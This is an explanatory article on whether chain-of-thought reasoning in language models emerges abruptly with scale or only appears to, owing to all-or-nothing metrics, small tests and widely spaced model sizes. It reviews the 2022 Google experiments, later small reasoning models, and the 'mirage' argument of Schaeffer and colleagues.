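# Chain-of-thought reasoning: metric artifact or qualitative change in model capability?

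## What exactly is in dispute?

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, instead of answering directly. The dispute began with a pattern reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which drew on many experiments. Written steps helped very large models with arithmetic word problems and other multi-step tasks, but smaller models gained nothing from them or did worse. The benefit seemed to appear suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. Some researchers concluded that a new kind of ability had emerged, which nobody could have predicted from smaller models. Others answered that the models had been improving steadily, and that the suddenness came from tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

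People still disagree about how abilities like chain-of-thought reasoning arise as models grow, and how to describe what happened, but no longer about whether the ability exists. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering, largely through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this method the basis of such models. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a classic problem in logic, on October 16, 2026, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds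 if not thousands of other results depended on that conjecture.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "Leiden" may split into "Lei" and "den". Given a stretch of text, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A program then picks one (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Everything a model writes comes about this way, one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it:

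$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a library has 4 shelves with 18 books each, and readers borrow 25 books and bring back 9. How many books are on the shelves? In direct answering, the model must write 56 immediately. With a chain of thought, it might write "4 × 18 = 72. 72 − 25 = 47. 47 + 9 = 56. The answer is 56." Predicting 56 is much easier once "47 + 9" is in the text than from the question alone. Mistakes carry forward in the same way, so a model that writes 4 × 18 = 62 will end at 46 if it does the rest correctly.

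In the 2022 experiments, researchers mostly got models to write steps by prompting. They put a few worked examples before the question, and the model continued in the same style. This didn't change the model's weights, so researchers could test the same model on the same question with and without steps. The claim about scale comes from comparing those results.

### Loss, scale and scores

The parameters of a model are the numbers that fix how it turns text into probabilities. Training sets them. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. Cross-entropy loss measures how well this has gone. It is the average, over $N$ tokens of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token:

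$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms, a true token adds 0.69 to the sum if its predicted probability was 0.5, 2.3 if it was 0.1, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. A lower loss is better. Researchers often report perplexity, $e^{L}$, instead. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, the uncertainty of a draw from ten equally likely tokens.

Scale refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. The GPT-3 models, which OpenAI described in 2020, ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained all of them on 300 billion tokens, and the compute rose from $2.25\times10^{20}$ to $3.14\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, or about six operations per parameter per token. The three quantities do not always increase together. Google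 DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but took a similar amount of compute because it trained on far more text.

Loss falls with striking regularity as scale grows. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work that followed this trend over more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) are much less regular, and there are at least two reasons to expect this.

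A model's loss and its benchmark scores can follow different curves for two reasons. First, most benchmarks only record whether the answer was right. Suppose three models of increasing size give the correct answer, 56, probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, while some wrong answer stays more probable throughout. The loss on the correct answer falls from 6.9 to 4.6 to 2.3, but if each model always gives its most probable answer, all three score zero despite the improvement. Second, loss is averaged over every kind of text, and arithmetic is a small part of what people write, so a model could improve abruptly at arithmetic and the average would hardly move. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't prove that each ability grows smoothly.

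### The 2022 definition

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add two signs of emergence, sharpness and unpredictability. As scale increases, performance stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above that level, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. In one of their examples, three-digit addition and subtraction, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute before the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

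They also call a technique emergent if it fails to help, or does harm, until the model is large enough, and they include chain of thought on this basis. In this case, the emergent quantity is the difference between two scores, one with written steps and one without. That difference can turn positive because the chains get better, because direct answering stalls, or for both reasons.

Both criteria are less precise than they look. How sharp a rise appears depends on how close the models are in size, and in 2022 they were far apart. The Gopher family that the paper plots goes from 7.1 billion parameters straight to 280 billion, so we cannot tell whether performance rose suddenly or gradually in between. Judging what counts as "near-random" also takes some discretion. Two of the paper's authors sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, by hand and labeled a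 task emergent if they both agreed that it was.

The threshold for the same ability also varies between models. LaMDA, a Google model family, needed about 68 billion parameters for the arithmetic task that GPT-3 managed at 13 billion. On 14 other BIG-Bench tasks, Google's later PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better data or a different architecture may explain this, but nobody ran the expensive experiments needed to find out. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

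The paper argues that because small models lack the ability, extrapolating from them cannot predict it. This follows only for extrapolation of the same score, since a series of zeros extrapolates to zero. Some other measurement of the small models might have made the improvement in larger models predictable.

### Three claims that come apart

The word "emergent" can mean three different things. The first is a jump, a sharp rise in ability over a small range of scale that would remain under a continuous metric (one that moves gradually with the model's probabilities). The second is unpredictability, where forecasts made from smaller models fail. The third is a change of process, where the model starts to solve problems by a different kind of computation. People often argue for one of these and conclude another, even though one can easily be true without the other.

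The way models solve a problem can change almost completely while their accuracy rises smoothly and predictably. Imagine five models, each larger than the last, that add pairs of numbers. They recall some sums from training text and get 60% of those right. They work out the rest column by column and get 90% of those right. Suppose the share they work out rises from 10% in the smallest model to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in the others. Overall accuracy is then 63%, 69%, 75%, 81% and 87%, a straight line that could be forecast from the first three models. Yet the smallest model recalls most of its sums, while the largest calculates most of them.

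Now imagine that two-digit addition appears abruptly at 1 billion parameters, three-digit addition at 3 billion and four-digit addition at 9 billion. Each rise is a real jump. But the thresholds triple each time, so a forecaster would expect five-digit addition at 27 billion, and the models may be running the same procedure over more columns. That would be a predictable jump without a change of process. (GPT-3 went from three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters to four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion. Two thresholds are too few to establish a pattern, but this is the kind of regularity that would make a jump predictable.)

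Forecasts can also fail when the curve is smooth. In the series below, each model uses three times the compute of the previous one, and the odds of a correct answer also triple. The test has 200 questions.

| Training compute (smallest model = 1) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 19.5% | 42.2% |
| Expected number correct out of 200 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 15 | 39 | 84 |

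The table shows no sudden jump. But someone with only the three smallest models would see roughly zero, one and two correct answers, and could not tell whether progress would continue or stall at 1%. A much larger test would help, as would a finer measure than right or wrong, if the trend in that measure continues.

Wei and colleagues took six BIG-Bench tasks that they considered emergent for LaMDA and plotted the cross-entropy loss on the target answers next to the usual scores. For models up to about 27 billion parameters, the scores were near chance but the loss was already improving, so the small models were getting better in a way the scores did not show. Even so, they could not tell from the loss curves at what scale the scores would rise sharply.

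A second case from the same paper involves an actual forecast by experts. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was responsible, and proposed a model of comparable size that reads text in both directions. Later, PaLM scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters with the same general design as GPT-3. This is decent evidence that the improvement was unpredictable, at least by the methods of 2020. It does not show whether the underlying improvement was sudden or what PaLM computes when it compares two sentences.

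An argument about scoring therefore bears directly on the jump, but on unpredictability only to the extent that a better metric yields better forecasts. It is almost irrelevant to the change of process, because two quite different computations can produce the same curve under any metric. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue similarly in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that, by the older standard of physics and complexity science, an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence. They adopt a criterion from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who ask for evidence that the network has reorganized internally, so that a simpler description of its workings predicts its behavior without reference to the individual weights.

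The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, goes further, arguing that disputes over metrics miss what emergence is. In his view, neural networks are complex nonlinear systems, like the weather, whose abilities belong to the whole and cannot in practice be derived from the behavior of single neurons. He cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by one part in ten billion can alter the trained network as much as using entirely new random starting weights. This shows how sensitive individual networks can be, but it supports his conclusion less than he suggests, because loss still follows a predictable curve across networks with quite different weights.

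The criterion that Berti and colleagues adopt has the advantage of being testable. Researchers can look for a compact circuit inside the model that tracks an ability, intervene on that circuit, and see whether the behavior changes. By the survey's count, researchers have begun to do this for a handful of abilities, while most of the 137 in the 2022 catalogue remain untested.

The dispute about chain of thought and scale is whether a large model that writes good steps is running a different kind of computation from a small model that writes bad ones, or the same kind with fewer errors. This is separate from the difference between writing steps and answering at once. A model of any size is clearly doing something different when it writes "4 × 18 = 72" on its way to 56 than when it gives the answer immediately.

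## At what model size does chain of thought start to help?

The figure of 100 billion parameters comes largely from one set of experiments at Google. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested five families of models on the same questions with and without written steps. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters now gain a great deal from chains of thought on many tasks, and some far smaller ones can write correct chains after the right training. The crossover, the scale at which chains stop hurting and start helping, has therefore moved to smaller models.

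### The experiments of 2022

The model families were GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM, OpenAI's Codex and Google's UL2. For four of the five sets of math word problems, the researchers wrote eight worked examples by hand and put all eight before every test question. For the fifth, a multiple-choice algebra test called AQuA, they used four examples from its training data. In one of the handwritten examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. For comparison, the researchers also tested the models using the same example problems with only the final answers. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

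GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems that take several steps each, was the hardest of the five arithmetic tests. These are the percentages of correct final answers:

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
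| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

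Every model below 10 billion parameters did worse with chains. The drops were small in percentage points because these models scored low even without them. The smallest LaMDA, for example, went from about 34 correct answers to about 5. Its chains, like those of other small models, were fluent but illogical. Small models also tended to repeat themselves or never give an answer that the scoring program could read. On AQuA, where each question has five answer options and guessing gets 20%, the smallest LaMDA scored 23.5% answering directly and 8.3% with chains. A score that far below chance suggests that it often picked no option, so some of the drop was probably due to answer format.

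"About 100 billion" parameters is a loose summary of this table. Chain of thought tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion parameters and was already improving LaMDA's at 68 billion. For both families, the crossover on GSM8K lies somewhere between 8 billion parameters and those sizes, but nobody tested either family at a size in between. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, gained only 0.3 points, or four questions. The table covers five sizes of LaMDA, four of GPT-3, three of PaLM, and one each of UL2 and Codex. The three smaller GPT-3 models belong to OpenAI's "001" series and the largest to the "002" series, so size may not be the only thing that changed between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

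With chain of thought, PaLM's scores rise by 26 points from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by 27 points from 62 to 540 billion. Each step is roughly an eightfold increase in size, so the scores lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size. But the three sizes are so far apart that there could also be a sudden jump between them, for example at 30 billion parameters.

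The crossover also depends on the task. On MultiArith, a set of easier problems that still need several steps, chains already helped the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, raising its accuracy from 4.2% to 15.8%. They also helped on a toy task of joining the last letters of two names ("Amy Brown" gives "yn"). There the 8-billion LaMDA rose from under 2% to about 11%, and the 62-billion PaLM from 7% to about 85%. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, PaLM still lost a point and a half with chains at 62 billion. On problems with only one step, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters did slightly worse with chains, since it was already getting 91% right without them.

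Results outside mathematics were similar but less dramatic. Chain of thought raised the largest PaLM model's score from 69% to 78% on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. On judging whether sentences about sports are plausible, it raised the score from 81% to 95%, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. But it lowered the score of GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters by six points on a test of everyday common sense.

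The wording of the examples also mattered. Three of the researchers independently wrote chains for the same problems, and LaMDA's GSM8K score ranged from 14.3% to 17.6%, well above direct answering in every case. But in a preliminary test on reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers couldn't write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, the task would have seemed beyond the model's ability.

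### Equations, dots and late reasoning

A chain of thought gives a model an equation, extra tokens during which to compute, and a reminder of relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested each separately. For comparison, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K with direct answers and 14.3% with full chains.

When the examples showed only an equation before the answer, LaMDA scored 5.4%. It had trouble turning the words into an equation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second. LaMDA wrote the muddled equation 4 + 20 × 0.25 and got 6. When it wrote the steps in words, it calculated 5 points for the second half and reached the correct total of 9. On ASDiv, whose problems are simpler, equations alone scored 45.9%, close to the 46.6% for full chains.

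In the second variant, the model wrote a row of dots, one for each character of the equation it would have needed, and then answered. It scored 6.4%. So extra tokens alone didn't help, at least in a model not trained to use them, though later experiments with filler tokens complicate this. The third variant put the reasoning after the answer. If the worked examples helped mainly by calling up knowledge from pretraining, they should have helped there too, but the model scored 6.1%.

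All of this rests on a gap of only eight points, because LaMDA did poorly on GSM8K with or without chains. The result is much clearer on the letter task, where LaMDA scored 77.5% with chains, 7.2% with dots, and zero when the reasoning came after the answer.

### What was in the chains

The researchers also read 100 of LaMDA's GSM8K chains by hand, 50 that ended in the right answer and 50 that didn't. Nearly all of the chains with right answers were sound. The paper's main text reports two that were right by luck, but its appendix reports only one. In that problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go indoors. LaMDA worked out that each third is 12 and gave 12 as the number left, without doing the subtraction.

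Of the 50 wrong chains, 4 had only an arithmetic error, 8 had a wrong number in otherwise sound reasoning, and 11 were missing one step. The other 27 needed substantial rewriting, mostly because the model had misunderstood the question, and 8 of those were also incoherent. Running the equations through an external calculator raised LaMDA's overall score only from 14.3% to 17.8%, so most of its failures had little to do with calculation. Almost half of the wrong chains were close to correct, but they received the same score as the incoherent ones.

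A smaller error analysis compared two sizes of PaLM. Of 45 errors by the 62-billion-parameter model, 20 came from misunderstanding the question and 18 from leaving out a step. The 540-billion-parameter model fixed a substantial portion of each kind. For example, when asked how many 6-inch pieces come from 4 feet of wire, the smaller model multiplied 4 by 6, while the larger one first converted feet to inches. The researchers looked only at problems the smaller model had got wrong, so they would have missed any that only the larger model got wrong. Still, they sensibly concluded that success with chain of thought probably depends on a variety of abilities, including arithmetic, understanding the question and staying on topic. There is no obvious reason why all of these should appear at the same model size.

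### Forty million or 175 billion

In their catalogue of emergent abilities, published the same year, Wei and colleagues listed the scale at which each ability or technique first appeared. Several entries involve written steps:

| Technique and task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad for 8-digit addition, with finetuning | LaMDA | 40 million | $8.9\times10^{19}$ |
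| Chain of thought, StrategyQA | PaLM | 62 billion | $2.9\times10^{23}$ |
| Chain of thought in several languages | PaLM | 62 billion | $2.9\times10^{23}$ |
| Chain of thought, math word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | $1.3\times10^{23}$ |
| Chain of thought without worked examples | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1\times10^{23}$ |

Each reported threshold is the smallest tested model size that showed a benefit. PaLM's next size down from 62 billion parameters was 8 billion, so the benefit could start anywhere between the two.

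The scratchpad in the first row is a chain of thought under another name, and it helped a LaMDA model 1,700 times smaller than the one that first gained on word problems. The smaller model had a narrow task, and researchers had finetuned it to write those particular steps, while the larger model had only a few examples in its prompt. So even in 2022, the evidence supported, at most, a minimum size for prompting general-purpose models of that period to reason about varied problems, not a minimum size for written steps in general.

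### How far the crossover has moved

Chain of thought helped models from 2024 at sizes where it had hurt models from 2022. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers on 25 tasks. Chain of thought raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

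The change on GSM8K is even larger. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 23% when answering directly, which is better than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM did without chains. With chains, all the models tested scored between 70% and 94%, compared with 57% for the largest PaLM. GSM8K is an old public test, so newer models may have been trained on its questions. But scores with chains were only 1.4 points lower on average on GSM-Symbolic, which varies the original problems, so memorized questions can't explain much of the improvement.

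The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 has a mode that writes out long reasoning and a mode that doesn't. It scores 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with the reasoning mode on and 41.7 with it off, according to the developers' figures cited in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design. This comparison differs slightly from the one from 2022, because a model may still write a few steps in its answer with its reasoning mode off.

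Chain of thought still does not help every small model. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which tests models on sorting astronomical observations into five classes, found the same pattern as in 2022. Reasoning added 7 to 12 points for three very large models, made little difference for a mid-sized Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, and clearly hurt the 4-billion version.

*Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) found something similar on CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test about court rulings. Seven of nine models lost accuracy with chains, including Llama 3.1 8B (by 8.8 points) and Qwen 2.5 7B (by 37.2). These same two models gained more than 20 points on average across the 25 tasks, so whether chains help at 8 billion parameters depends on the task, even for one model. The paper suggests that the models lose track of the answer format while writing, which would be the same problem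 as on AQuA. Format can also favor chains. On another legal task, one weak model gained 43.8 points from them, largely because so many of its direct answers had been unreadable.

*Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025) tested 23 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and placed a critical threshold at about 1.6 billion. Part of the evidence comes from logic puzzles with invented words, such as "Sterpuses are transparent. Wren is a sterpus. Prove: Wren is transparent." A program compared each model's written proof with a correct one. On proof by contradiction, the largest GPT-2, with 1.54 billion parameters, solved none of 100 problems, while a version of Stable LM 2 with 1.64 billion solved 22. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, the same GPT-2 scored 20%, no better than guessing, and the base Stable LM 2 scored 43%.

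A difference of 100 million parameters probably doesn't explain this. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Stable LM 2 is about five years newer and was trained on a much wider collection that included mathematical web pages. On the logic puzzles, GPT-2 was also given only three worked examples, while the other models got eight, because more would not fit in its input. The threshold also varies between rules of logic. For proof by cases, the paper puts it near 1.1 billion parameters, yet it also reports that OpenELM, with 270 million parameters, scored 41% on that rule before any finetuning. All these scores measure whether a model can write a correct chain, not whether the chain beats a direct answer.

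### Teaching small models to write chains

If small models write bad chains, one remedy is distillation, which trains them on good chains from a larger model. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) cites work on this by Magister and colleagues from 2022, the same year as the original experiments.

The most direct evidence on emergence came a year later, in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (2023), which trained small models to do multi-step math at the expense of their other abilities. Before this training, the models' chain-of-thought scores barely improved with size. Afterward, they rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size, as large models' scores do. The paper concludes that chain of thought "might not be an emergent ability". The near-absence of improvement at small sizes was therefore due to how those models had been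 trained. But the result doesn't show how scores change with size in general-purpose models, which the original claim was about.

Hsiao and Dutta tried the same remedy on a smaller scale, finetuning six models with at most 355 million parameters on about 1,600 worked proofs. On the four easier rules of logic, all six rose above 90%. Results on the harder rules were erratic. On proof by contradiction, one 135-million-parameter model went from 3% to 42% and the 270-million-parameter OpenELM from 3% to 46%, but another 135-million-parameter model fell from 3% to zero. On proof by cases, OpenELM improved from 41% to 66%, while both 135-million-parameter models dropped to zero. With so few examples and such small models, success seems to depend on details that nobody has identified.

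Today's teacher models write much longer chains that include checking their work and trying alternatives. Training on these chains can make a small model much worse at first. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) finetuned nine models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 220,000 math solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. After 8,000 solutions, accuracy fell across all the model families, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 dropped to about a quarter of its original score. Scores recovered with more examples. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 50% to 45%, then passed its original score after 16,000 solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 32,000 to get slightly ahead of its original score. The 0.5-billion-parameter model was still behind after all 220,000, at 11% compared with 14% originally.

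Luo and colleagues attribute the dip to models imitating the style of long reasoning before learning its substance. After training on 8,000 examples, Qwen models re-examined their work in about 75% of answers, up from under 5%, and their answers became far longer, which gave errors more chances to accumulate. The original 3-billion-parameter model solved one arithmetic problem, whose answer is 11,440, in a few lines. After 8,000 examples, it wrongly added 59 to 11,250 to get 11,299, repeated the mistake each time it checked over thousands of tokens, and settled on 11,430. A version trained on 64,000 examples checked its work just as much and got the problem right.

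All nine models could already write short chains before this training, so the experiment compares long chains with short ones. It still shows that more training data alone can lower the model size at which long chains start to help. After 8,000 examples, long chains hurt performance even at 14 billion parameters, but after 32,000 they were starting to help at 1.5 billion. Reinforcement learning lowered the threshold further. The 0.5-billion-parameter model, trained on 128,000 long solutions and then rewarded for correct answers, finished 13% above its baseline.

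Developers have since built even smaller reasoning models. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) cite the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and models distilled from DeepSeek's as evidence against the assumption that reasoning emerges only at large size. In 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute TII released a 0.6-billion-parameter model, pretrained directly on long reasoning traces, that outperforms larger reasoning models. The same series includes a reasoning model with 90 million parameters, the Falcon-LLM Team's *Falcon H1R Tiny 90M* (2026). To show that the chains of thought are responsible for such performance, someone has to test the same small model with and without them, as Google did in 2022.

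Some kinds of reasoning don't work on small models. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested five styles of reasoning on 15 models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. Styles that explore several branches and backtrack from dead ends helped on open-ended puzzles but failed on the smaller models, which tended to guess early and fail to follow instructions about how to reason. A small model may well be large enough to benefit from listing steps but still far too small to benefit from searching.

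### What a moving threshold can and can't show

Chain of thought has started to help at 40 million parameters, at a few billion and at more than 60 billion, depending on the task, the prompt, the training data and the training method. This variation counts against a popular interpretation of the 2022 results, that a model needs roughly 100 billion parameters before it can reason in steps at all. The small models of 2022 failed partly because of their training.

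A better training recipe could lower a sharp threshold from 60 billion parameters to 4 billion and leave it just as sharp, much as water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain but still boils abruptly. The lower crossover therefore doesn't show that the change was gradual. Nor does a crossover prove a jump, since two smooth curves can cross. Telling a gradual change from an abrupt one would require training models with the same recipe at many closely spaced sizes on either side of the crossover. PaLM, the cleanest of the 2022 families, had one model below the crossover and two above.

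## How can a metric make smooth progress look like a jump?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the idea that all-or-nothing scoring can hide steady progress into a small mathematical model, and tested it on language models and vision networks. They argue that the same model outputs can show a jump under one metric and gradual progress under another.

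Researchers had already suspected that a metric could make smooth progress look like a jump. The BIG-Bench team had noticed that accuracy could rise abruptly while cross-entropy loss did not. Wei and colleagues had warned that exact match, which gives full credit for a completely correct answer and none otherwise, could make many small improvements look like emergence when answers are long. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because they also saw sudden rises on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an option.

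### From loss to exact match

Take a family of models whose loss on the correct tokens falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$\ell(N)=\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-a}$$

Here $c$ and $a$ are positive constants. Since loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the correct token is $p=e^{-\ell}$, which rises smoothly toward 1 as the models grow.

Now suppose that the answer is $L$ tokens long and the test requires all of them to be right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

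$$\text{exact match}\approx p^{L}=e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

A gentler metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, the expected distance is about $L(1-p)$, which falls in a straight line as $p$ rises. (The paper's appendix has a slip here, with $L(1-\epsilon)$ for an error rate of $\epsilon$ where it should have $L\epsilon$. The formula in the main text is right.)

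For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, the two metrics compare as follows:

| Chance that each digit is right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.03% | 3% | 17% | 59% | 90% |
| Expected wrong digits | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If errors on each digit of a five-digit answer are independent, raising per-digit accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to exact match, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. The expected number of wrong digits falls by one in both cases.

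Charts of emergent abilities usually put the logarithm of model size or compute on the horizontal axis. Slides from ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026) give the exact-match curve as $e^{-Ae^{-\alpha x}}$, where $x$ is the logarithm of model size and $\alpha$ plays the role of $a$ above. Answer length affects only $A$, so a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right without changing its steepness. With $a=1$, a model must be five times larger to reach any given exact-match level on five digits than on one. If loss only halves with each tenfold increase in size, it must be about 210 times larger.

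Miranda gave a different account in an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), saying that sharp jumps should occur even for one-token answers and that longer answers should make them worse. By the paper's formula, longer answers make the rise later but no steeper. The later rise can still look like emergence, because researchers who test models of 1 to 100 billion parameters may find that single-digit accuracy is already high while five-digit exact match is only starting to rise from zero.

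How steeply exact match rises depends on $a$, which sets how fast the loss falls. With $a=1$, going from 10% to 90% exact match takes a 22-fold increase in size. If the loss only halves with each tenfold increase in size, it takes a 28,000-fold increase, which is too gradual to look like a jump. The explanation therefore works only if the loss on these particular answers falls fast.

In OpenAI's original GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the 13-billion-parameter model solved under 10% of three-digit additions when given examples in the prompt, and the 175-billion-parameter model solved 80.2%. If we take the formula literally, the total loss on an answer fell from at least 2.3 to 0.22, more than tenfold, while the number of parameters grew about 13-fold. Loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly. This doesn't refute the argument, because Schaeffer and colleagues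 use the power law only as an illustration and need only a smooth fall, but smooth progress at arithmetic could still be extremely rapid.

### Too few questions and too few models

A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability 0.2 gets all five right about once in 3,125 attempts. On a test of roughly 3,000 questions, it would average about one correct answer and score zero more than a third of the time. OpenAI used 2,000 problems for each arithmetic task in 2020. On a test of that size, such a model would score zero slightly more than half the time, and a reader of the chart would conclude that it cannot do the task at all.

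Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution. A test with $n$ questions cannot measure a success rate much below $1/n$. Some BIG-Bench tests are small. The one on logical arguments has 32 questions, so each extra correct answer raises the score by about three percentage points.

As with Gopher and PaLM, wide gaps between model sizes can also mislead. GPT-3 models solved the following numbers of the 2,000 two-digit multiplication problems, again with examples in the prompt:

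| Parameters | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 2,000 | 27 | 58 | 54 | 57 | 85 | 122 | 141 | 584 |

The last step looks like a leap partly because it increases model size 13-fold, while each earlier step less than triples it. Even the smallest model already got some of the problems right.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

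Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 because its arithmetic was a prominent example of emergence and the public could query the models. In March 2023, OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model two worked examples and then asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. When the correct answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy followed the familiar pattern, staying flat and then rising steeply as model size increased.

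They then scored the same outputs by edit distance instead. Performance now improved gradually with model size and worsened roughly in proportion to answer length, as the formula predicts.

They then went back to exact match and generated more problems. On this larger test, all four models scored above chance on both tasks, so even the small models could solve some of the problems. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. This is probably the more convincing result, since it doesn't depend on choosing a more lenient metric.

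The smoothness of the edit-distance curve is harder to judge. The curve comes from only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the second largest, so it could miss a sudden change between them. The experiment also counts digits rather than the tokens used in the derivation, and one GPT-3 token can contain several digits.

Edit distance can also misrepresent the size of an arithmetic error, because it counts character changes. The sum of 4,567 and 5,433 is 10,000. A model that writes 9999 is off by one but gets an edit distance of five, while a model that writes 90000 is off by 80,000 and gets a distance of one.

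Partial credit can also reward estimation. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models confidently gave the correct first digit of 592 × 392, which is 232,064. According to the paper, the models are unlikely to have carried out the multiplication. Rounding to 600 × 400 gives the same first digit. So a larger model that gets more digits right may have become better at estimating without getting closer to multiplying correctly.

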